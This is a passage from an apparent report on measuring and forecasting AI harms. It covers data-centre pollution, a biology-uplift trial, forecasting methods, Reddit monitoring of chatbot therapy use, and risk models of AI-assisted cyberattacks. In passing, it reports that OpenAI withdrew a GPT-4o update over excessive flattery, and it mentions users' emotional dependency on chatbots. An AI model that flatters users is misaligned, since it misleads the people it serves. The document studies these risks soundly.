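Researchers have since measured one of the steps that Han and colleagues had to model. In the preprint *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to study gas turbines in Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border, that power Colossus 2, a data centre run by the AI company SpaceXAI. Using a form of difference-in-differences, the team compared nitrogen dioxide near the turbines with levels 10 to 20 km away, then compared that gap with the gap on the same days and at the same hours in the two previous years.

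From April to July 2026, the gap grew by about 49% of the earlier local average (interval 26% to 74%). This increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations. It grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind of them. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times their combined emissions to produce it. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the turbines polluted the air around them, even though the nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 km away.

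The death counts still come from models. Qiang and colleagues estimate 4.4 deaths a year from fine particles. Using a different air-pollution model raises the estimate to 6.0, and using a newer health study in the main model raises it to 8.5. These figures exclude any harm from breathing nitrogen dioxide directly.

They also measure the turbines against having no power source at all, which isn't the only possible counterfactual. Turbines without catalytic filters emit about 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, those with filters emit 0.04 kg, and the marginal plants on the regional grid emit 0.18 kg. The fleet as a whole emits about 216 kg an hour, which implies an average output of roughly 590 megawatts. If each kilogram does the same harm wherever a plant releases it, the estimates would be:

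| Alternative to the turbines | Emissions in that case | Extra emissions from the turbines | Extra deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No data centre | 0 kg an hour | 216 kg an hour | 4.4 |
| The same power from the grid | 106 | 110 | 2.2 |
| Turbines that all have filters | 24 | 192 | 3.9 |

The choice of counterfactual can even determine whether an effect counts as a harm or a benefit. A data centre whose turbines all had filters would emit about 80 kg less nitrogen oxides an hour than the grid plants that would otherwise supply it, but 24 kg more than if it had never been built. These figures leave out other pollutants. Including sulphur dioxide would make the grid look worse if some of its extra power came from coal.

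Death records won't show which estimate is right. Suppose all 4.4 deaths occurred among the 116,000 people who live in the pollution hotspot. About 1,000 of them would die in an ordinary year, and that number typically varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, which would hide the extra deaths. The actual deaths would be even harder to detect, because only half of the modeled deaths fall within about 150 km of the turbines.

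### Biological misuse

The pathway from a language model to a biological attack is much longer. Someone has to want to cause harm, obtain what they need, succeed at difficult laboratory work, avoid being caught and then carry out the attack. An AI model could affect several of these steps, and most people who attempt them try to hide what they are doing.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked on five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers blocked AI models for the internet group, and only four of its 76 members reported using AI to help with the study.

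Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk is 0.79, but the interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people succeeded. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. A study would need about 320 people per group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier, which is four times as many as this one had.

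Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. These results point towards a modest benefit, but the analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one would be, and people who get further through a task may still not finish it.

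Even a precise result would not have measured AI's effect on attacks, because laboratory success is only a surrogate outcome. AI could double the success rate without causing any attacks if nobody with access to a laboratory wanted to carry one out, or if those who did failed at another step. It could also cause attacks without changing the success rate, by persuading more people to try. The trial can't detect either possibility because the researchers recruited the participants, set the goal and provided the laboratory.

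The participants also differed from likely attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They worked alone for eight weeks, while an attacker might have partners and years to practise. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and their AI models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't establish the effect of 2026 models. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was physical technique, and better written answers might not help much with that. A new trial with current models could measure the change, but only in laboratory work, which differs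 from carrying out an attack.

### Physical and social harms compared

The table sets these three pathways beside two social outcomes from earlier sections.

| Outcome | Use | Steps in between | Final outcome | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless car crashes | Mileage known for Waymo only | Crash reports | Injuries recorded, deaths too rare to compare | Human drivers on similar roads |
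| Deaths from data-centre pollution | Electricity use partly known | Pollution measured at one site, otherwise modelled | Modelled | Depends on the alternative power source |
| Biological attacks | Number of attempts unknown | One trial of laboratory work | Too rare to measure an effect | Known only for the laboratory work |
| Success of online petitions | Dates of access known | Text of every petition | Comments recorded | Australia, for eleven weeks |
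| Employment of young workers | Mostly unrecorded | Hiring recorded, reasons for it unknown | Payroll records | Less exposed occupations, but disputed |

Physical harm can be harder to trace than social harm. Researchers could check whether Change.org's AI tool made petitions more successful, but nobody can do the equivalent for deaths from data-centre pollution. Although scientists understand how fine particles damage the body much better than they understand why people support a petition, they can't calculate how many deaths the pollution causes because some of the quantities in the causal chain are missing.

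Governments could supply some of those quantities at little cost. They could require every driverless car company to report its mileage by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, and install air monitors near large on-site turbines before the turbines start running. But no reporting rule will reveal how many people are secretly attempting biological misuse.

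## What can be forecast without knowing the causal mechanism?

Some forecasts are possible even when nobody knows what causes a harm. Suppose a psychiatric hospital has admitted about ten patients with delusions about chatbots in each of the past eight quarters. It can plan for about ten more next quarter even if chatbots made none of them ill, as long as the pattern continues. But the hospital can't tell from the pattern whether asking patients to give up chatbots would reduce admissions.

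A forecast estimates P(Y | what we have seen so far) and relies on a pattern that lasts until the date being forecast. Predicting a policy's effect means comparing P(Y | do(policy)) with P(Y | do(no policy)), which requires a causal claim because the policy may change the pattern.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. To forecast serious incidents involving a product, an analyst defines what qualifies as an incident and counts how many occurred over a known period. The simplest method then assumes that the rate stays constant and that one incident doesn't make another more likely.

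Six incidents in three years suggest a rate of two a year. But the same division gives a rate of zero for a product with no incidents in ten years, and ten quiet years don't make an incident impossible. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a range of possible rates and using the data to narrow it. A common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives a rate λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After n incidents in T years, the weight on each rate is proportional to:

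λ^(n − ½) × e^(−λT)

If the true rate is λ, the chance of no incident in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives:

P(at least one incident) = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + ½)

For the coming year, t is 1, and the two products have these probabilities of at least one incident:

- six incidents in three years: 1 − (3/4)^6.5 ≈ 85%
- no incidents in ten years: 1 − (10/11)^0.5 ≈ 5%

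The choice of prior hardly matters for the first product. If the analyst instead gave every rate equal weight, the exponent would be n + 1 and the forecast would rise from 85% to 87%. For the second product, the forecast would nearly double, from 5% to 9%. When something has never happened, the forecast depends heavily on the prior, which the analyst can't check against the data.

The assumption that incidents are independent can matter even more. If two faulty updates caused all six incidents, the analyst has only two independent events, and the chance of another faulty update causing incidents next year is 1 − (3/4)^2.5, or about 51%. The choice of comparable cases matters too. Only one of the six incidents involved a companion chatbot, so an analyst who counts only companion chatbot incidents would put the chance of another next year at 35%.

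The formula also uses only the total, so it gives the same answer whether the yearly counts were 2, 2 and 2 or 0, 1 and 5. If the rate were constant, the chance of at least five of the six incidents falling in the final year would be less than 2%, so the second series is a good reason to doubt that the rate is constant.

One likely reason for a rising count is growing use. The analyst can allow for this by assuming a constant rate per user instead of per year. Let U be the total use so far and u the expected use next year:

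P(at least one incident) = 1 − (U / (U + u))^(n + ½)

Suppose the first product had 100 million users in its first year, 200 million in its second and 400 million in its third, and is expected to have 800 million next year. The probability of an incident then rises from 85% to 99%, and the expected number of incidents from 2.2 to 7.4. Growth changes the forecast for the second product more. If its use doubled every year, people would use it slightly more next year than in the previous ten years combined, and the probability of an incident would be 29% instead of 5%.

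The same figures could come from growth in reporting. If use stayed flat but the share of harms reported doubled every year, the calculation would correctly forecast 7.4 reports next year, even though harm had not increased. That forecast would be useful to an office that handles complaints but would mislead a hospital planning for the harms themselves.

### Extending a trend

When a quantity has been changing steadily, a forecaster can assume that it will keep changing at the same pace. METR has a well-known trend of this kind, in the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows each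 year by a factor of:

2^(365/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each of three start dates. The table applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the longest in that update.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
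| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about 40. The confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days and excludes both of the other estimates. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the measurements, but not for uncertainty about which start date to use.

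The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Estimates for the newest models depend most on the new set's 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR has timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

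A long series has more data, but a recent one may better reflect how developers now build models. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post by a METR researcher, the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher found their own forecasts for 2026 much too conservative only a month after making them. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, whose estimate of growth falls between METR's two faster rates, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep up that increase, it argues, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their computing costs. This argument may be wrong, but it addresses why the recent trend was faster, a causal question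 on which anyone choosing between the trends needs a view.

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not predict harm, because METR measures success at software tasks, and harm also depends on access, use and people's behaviour. Suppose a coding assistant does 10 million tasks this year and causes serious damage in one of every 100,000, or 100 cases. Next year a more capable version does 50 million tasks and causes serious damage in one of every million, or 50 cases. Harm has halved even though capability and use have both grown. Harm could also rise suddenly. If a certain kind of cyberattack takes 30 hours of skilled work, models with shorter horizons may cause no such attacks for years, and forecasters could not predict the first one from a graph of past attacks.

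A forecaster can avoid this problem by extending a trend in the harm itself, if someone has measured it well. In the American payroll records, the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 23% in May 2027, whatever the cause. But the cause affects how long the trend is likely to last, since a gap due to interest rates should eventually shrink, while one due to AI may keep growing.

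### Asking people and scoring their answers

Forecasters can also ask people for their judgement, which is often the only option when a harm has no past cases to count or trend to extend. The question has to be precise enough for someone to check the answer later. "Will AI damage young people's mental health by 2028?" is too vague to settle to everyone's satisfaction. A version that could be checked is "Will more than 30% of adults under 25 report moderate depression in a named survey in 2028?", but it leaves out AI's role.

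In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, researchers collected such forecasts from 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Over four months, participants made predictions about catastrophic risks in four stages of deliberation, with incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

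Once the outcome is known, researchers often use the Brier score to measure accuracy:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, she expects to score:

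p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

This is lowest when f equals p, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare harms. Suppose 100 separate disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly answers 1% every time, while another answers 0%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, and then the second forecaster gets the better score. By the sample-size reasoning for rare outcomes, it would take about 3,000 such questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

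Researchers usually combine individual forecasts into one, often by taking the median. If five people answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the last person had said 90%. The mean is 19.4%. For any group, the mean forecast has a useful property:

average individual Brier score = Brier score of the mean + variance of the forecasts

The variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Combining forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

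### How good have the forecasts been?

By 2025, researchers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The forecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
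| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both groups' forecasts were too low, so pooling them could not have removed the error.

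Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology. The same superforecasters and experts expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to collect far more in 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Raising every forecast about AI would have made the forecast of public concern less accurate.

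Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. When a harm has a reliable past trend, extending that trend is a sensible default, and experts should have to explain why they depart from it.

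The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. A median doesn't show either one. In a later wave, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts of AI's technical progress were again low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030. The panel's eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about near-term progress on METR's time horizon, so researchers should be able to check some of the answers soon.

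There is much less evidence about forecasts of harm. The resolved questions from 2022 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and technology, but the AI questions were about progress, not harm from deployment. Giving a low probability to a disaster that doesn't happen within three years is weak evidence of skill, because forecasts of 0.1% and 3% would both look good afterwards. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also unrelated to what people believed about long-run risks, so it doesn't show whose warnings to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit such risks badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

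The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported in July that, according to 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical capability threshold no earlier than 2030. Researchers could check that forecast, and it was wrong, because AI had already reached the threshold in early 2025. Nobody can check the estimated increase in epidemic risk in the same way, since even an epidemic would not reveal how likely it had been without AI.

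Questions about social outcomes are easier to settle, but the answers still don't identify the cause. The panel forecast the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. The median expert expects this share to stay close to its current low level, and some panellists name AI as a reason. If the share does stay low, the forecast will have been correct, but the cause could be remote work or slow growth.

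AI models may soon make forecasts like these cheap to produce. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their Brier scores appeared better than those of the human crowd but were significantly worse than those of expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems have likely since caught up on the institute's benchmark. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems in Metaculus's comparisons as of May 2026. Better forecasters, whether human or AI, would still face the shortage of resolved questions about harm.

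### Early warnings from Reddit

A leading indicator is something that tends to change before the outcome of interest does, but it doesn't have to cause that outcome. For example, complaints on a forum might warn of a harm, but deleting them would not prevent it.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tested this idea on 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 in the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They used software to sort the posts into topics and tracked each topic's share of the total. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

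Both topics began to grow faster around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The date is approximate because the statistical model allowed trends to change only on the dates of 12 major releases. If growth had sped up a few weeks earlier or later, the estimated date would probably still have been that of GPT-4o's release. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim.

The researchers then asked how soon someone watching the forum could have noticed. Running an ordinary statistical test on the posts every day would produce many false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The researchers instead used a sequential test, which limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often someone checked. The test raised an alert if a topic's share of posts rose clearly more than 5% above its past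 level. The alert for therapy posts would have come on 29 October 2024.

The alert would have come about six months before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after its excessive flattery caused a public controversy. It would not have preceded all press coverage, since Dai and colleagues list a Washington Post article on AI therapy from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. Journalists then lacked evidence of how widespread the behaviour was, because most of their stories were about individuals. The alert would also have come five and a half months after GPT-4o's release, when many people had already been using the model for months.

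The 10% limit on false alarms applies to claims that a topic has grown, not to claims that people are being harmed. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact. Posts about attachment aren't a count of harm either. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI companions and found that 71.0% mentioned no harm and 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction.

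Suppose such a monitor tracks 50 topics, five of which precede a harm. It raises alerts for four of those five and for 16 other topics that grow for harmless reasons. All 20 alerts are correct about growth, but only four (20%) warn of harm. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alert leads someone to spend a day reading posts, but not if it leads a company to withdraw its product.

The true proportion for Reddit is unknown. Dai and colleagues found that a topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time as therapy, though few people would have treated it as a warning. A topic on medical and psychological advice would have raised one later. The monitor can also miss a real change. It would never have raised an alert if it had used the version of the therapy topic learned from posts up to March 2023. The researchers chose therapy after its importance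 had become clear, so a fairer test would run the monitor on every topic from the start and check which alerts preceded a measured harm.

Posts also reflect what people find worth posting about, which may differ greatly from what they do. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional engagement. A study from OpenAI's economics team had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as social or emotional. Dai and colleagues see the gap as some evidence that emotional use matters more than its frequency suggests. That is reasonable, but upset people are also more likely to post.

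Company data would make a better indicator because they cover users who never post. The International AI Safety Report (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. If OpenAI published the figure every month, researchers could see whether it rises before hospital visits or diagnoses do. Evidence that the two are linked is still poor. The report describes research on AI's psychological effects as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

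### When a conditional forecast misleads

Policymakers often ask forecasters what will happen if they take some action. A conditional forecast can be accurate and still point to the wrong decision, even though it seems to answer their question.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Its developer runs tests and pauses deployment in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of calm ones. Without a pause, the chance of serious harm is 30% if the model is dangerous and 1% if it isn't. A pause halves the risk in both cases. Out of 10,000 such models, we would expect:

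| | Paused | Harm after a pause | Not paused | Harm without a pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 1,600 | 240 (15%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Calm | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 7,200 | 72 (1%) |
| All | 2,400 | 244 (10.2%) | 7,600 | 192 (2.5%) |

An excellent forecaster would therefore give these answers:

P(harm | pause) = 10.2%

P(harm | no pause) = 2.5%

Pausing always halves the risk of harm, yet harm is four times as likely among paused models as among the others. The danger of the model is a confounder, because it leads to both pauses and harm. Two thirds of paused models are dangerous, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who read these numbers causally would wrongly conclude that pausing quadruples the risk.

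To find the effect of a pause, we have to give dangerous and calm models the same weights in both calculations:

P(harm | do(pause)) = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 3.4%

P(harm | do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

The conditional forecasts are still useful to people who aren't deciding whether to pause. Before any announcement, the overall chance of harm is 4.4%. A hospital or insurer that hears of a pause should raise its estimate to 10.2%, because the pause is evidence that the developer has found something wrong. The developer would be wrong to use the same figure as a reason to carry on.

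A better approach is to tell forecasters what the developer's tests found, then ask how likely harm is with and without a pause. In this example, their answers for a dangerous model would be 15% with a pause and 30% without one, which is the correct comparison. In practice, the developer may know other things that the forecasters don't, and any of those could also be a confounder. Forecasters could instead consider a pause unrelated to danger, such as one that a court orders in a copyright dispute.

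These forecasts are hard to score because, if the developer doesn't pause, nobody finds out what would have happened after a pause. Researchers normally cancel the question in that case, which would happen 76% of the time in this example. The developer could make some of the forecasts both causal and checkable by agreeing in advance to decide a small share of borderline cases by lottery. For those cases, P(harm | pause) would equal P(harm | do(pause)).

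## How can partial knowledge of a causal pathway be used?

When no lottery or other fair comparison exists, the data still rule out some effects. Partial identification means finding the range of effects that fit the data and stated assumptions. The economist Charles Manski, who developed the approach from about 1990, recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and showing what each stronger one adds. He warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

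### Putting bounds on an effect

Suppose 40% of people use an AI system, and over a year 20% of users and 15% of non-users come to some harm. We want to know the average effect of use, which compares a world where everyone uses the system with one where nobody does. Each world has a part we can observe and a part we can't:

E[Y(1)] = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × (non-users' risk if they had used it)

E[Y(0)] = 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × (users' risk if they hadn't)

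Without further assumptions, the two unknown risks could be anything from 0 to 100%. If everyone used the system, between 8% and 68% of people would be harmed. If nobody did, between 9% and 49% would be. The effect is therefore between −41 percentage points (8 − 49) and +59 percentage points (68 − 9).

That range is 100 points wide and includes zero. This would be true whatever the survey found and however many people it covered, because we see only one of the two possible outcomes for each person. But before the survey, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100, so the data have halved the range.

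To narrow it further, we have to assume something about outcomes we can't observe. One common assumption is that higher-risk people choose to use the system, so users would be at least as likely as non-users to come to harm if everybody used it, and also if nobody did. Non-users' risk with the system is then at most 20%, so E[Y(1)] is at most 8 + 12 = 20%. Users' risk without the system is at least 15%, so E[Y(0)] is at least 9 + 6 = 15%. The effect is therefore at most +5 points, the raw gap between users and non-users.

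Another possible assumption is that using the system never improves anyone's outcome. In that case, the average effect on harm can't be below zero.

| Assumptions | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −41 points | +59 points |
| People at higher risk choose to use it | −41 | +5 |
| Use never protects anyone | 0 | +59 |
| Both | 0 | +5 |

Among a million people, the last row means between 0 and 50,000 extra cases. A regulator who would restrict the system only if it harmed more than one person in ten could decide against restricting it without further evidence, provided she believed both assumptions.

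She might have good reasons to doubt them. The assumption about who uses the system fails if users are richer or healthier than other people, or if people avoid the system because they have noticed it is bad for them. If 30% of non-users would be harmed by using it, E[Y(1)] is 26%, and the effect could be as high as 11 points.

The claim that using a chatbot never protects anyone is hard to believe, since the Danish hospital records included patients who seemed to benefit. A weaker claim, that the system protects at most 3% of people, might be easier to accept. The range of possible effects then becomes −3 to +5 points.

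Sometimes the data show that the assumptions can't all be true. In the earlier example of well-off people who used a chatbot more, 18% of users and 19% of non-users were depressed, although the chatbot raised everyone's risk by five points. The effect would be at most −1 point if people at higher risk chose to use the chatbot, and at least zero if it never protected anyone. No number satisfies both conditions, so at least one assumption is wrong, in this case the one about who uses the chatbot.

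### Multiplying the steps

Bounds require almost no knowledge of how a harm happens. A risk model requires more, because it represents the pathway as linked steps and assigns each one a probability or a quantity, but it can produce an estimate even where nobody has compared users with non-users.

Suppose scammers send 1,000 messages a year to the customers of a small bank. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, and each victim loses $500:

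1,000 × 2% × $500 = $10,000

AI might help the scammers write more messages and make them more convincing. If it multiplies attempts by 1.5 and the success rate by 1.4, the customers lose:

1,500 × 2.8% × $500 = $21,000

Nobody knows these multipliers exactly. The number of attempts might be multiplied by 1 to 3, and the success rate by 0.8 to 2. The success rate could fall if receiving more messages makes customers suspicious. Under these ranges, losses could be from 1,000 × 1.6% × $500 = $8,000 to 3,000 × 4% × $500 = $60,000.

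This range depends on somebody's judgement of the multipliers and on the assumption that AI doesn't change the loss per victim, whereas the bounds in the table follow from data.

The range also doesn't show how likely the extremes are. For that, we need to know whether the two multipliers tend to be high together. Suppose each is equally likely to be at its lowest or highest value:

| Relationship between the multipliers | Average loss | Chance of losing $60,000 |
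| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | $28,000 | 25% |
| Both high or both low | $34,000 | 50% |
| One high, the other low | $22,000 | 0% |

A more capable language model would probably raise both, as in the second row. The third row would be more realistic if customers grew wary as the number of messages increased. A modeller who assumes independence without thinking about it could be wrong in either direction.

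### Steps that depend on each other

The 2% success rate covers two steps, because a customer has to reply to the message and then pay. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers would reply, and 50 would pay if all 1,000 were asked for money. Multiplying 10% by 5% gives 0.5%, or five victims.

But the customers who reply are likely to be the more trusting ones. If 20 of the 50 who would pay are among the 100 who reply, there are 20 victims, four times as many. The correct calculation uses the probability of paying among people who have replied:

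P(reply and pay) = P(reply) × P(pay | reply) = 10% × 20% = 2%

The error grows with the number of steps. For example, an attack might have five steps and rely on an AI system that is equally likely to be good or bad at this kind of work. If the system is good, each step succeeds 90% of the time; if it is bad, each succeeds 30% of the time. The average success rate for a step is 60%, and multiplying this rate across the five steps gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The true chance that the whole attack succeeds is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%.

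### What happens when the bank responds

Now suppose the bank starts to delay suspicious payments, which stops half of the scams that would have succeeded. Losses with AI then fall from $21,000 to $10,500, only slightly more than the original $10,000. Someone comparing the two years might conclude that AI had little effect.

Whether that is right depends on why the bank acted. If it introduced the delay because of AI, customers would have lost $10,000 without AI. AI's effect is then $500 in losses, plus whatever the delay costs the bank and its customers. If the bank had planned the delay anyway, losses without AI would have been $5,000, and AI's effect is $5,500. AI's effect on losses is 11 times as large in the second case, although the observed losses are the same in both.

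A model with fixed multipliers also leaves out how scammers respond. If AI makes scams more profitable, more people may take them up, and scammers may target another bank's customers when one bank introduces delays.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed attempts to build risk models of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form as the scam example:

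yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They split the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that divides them into 14 categories. For each step, the researchers ask how likely it is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded. This avoids the mistake in the scam example of multiplying 10% by 5%.

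Splitting an attack into steps this way can reveal bottlenecks. A step that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve, while one that succeeds 5% of the time could become up to 20 times as likely to succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes SaferAI's earlier work, gives the example of moving through a large codebase, a step that might rarely succeed without a language model.

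The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using reports from security companies, governments and the press. They then asked experts how the quantities would change as AI improves, because no data link AI's performance on tests to damage from real attacks. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI system that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty.

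Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each person. The experts gave a best guess, a range and their reasons, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total damage. Each run used values from a single expert, so one pessimistic expert's high estimates were combined with each other.

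For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

### What the models found, and whether to believe it

In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

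To compare the factors, Murray and colleagues took the logarithm of each multiplier, which turns multiplication into addition. In the scam example, extra attempts account for about 55% of the increase on a log scale (log 1.5 / log 2.1), and better messages account for about 45% (log 1.4 / log 2.1).

Expected damage fell in two models, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The drop could also have a statistical explanation. Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates for a world without AI. If an attack usually costs $1 million but occasionally costs $50 million, an estimate that leaves out the rare case will have a lower average, even if AI has changed nothing.

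The ransomware model, which both the experts and Claude estimated, gives another reason for caution. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

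Agreement with experts would not prove the models right, because the experts could be wrong. Nobody has tested the results against actual losses. Murray and colleagues say their method has been validated because it has been applied extensively to cyberattacks, but this shows only that people can use the method, not that its answers are correct. They acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to test the models properly. The paper on cyberattacks calls its results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

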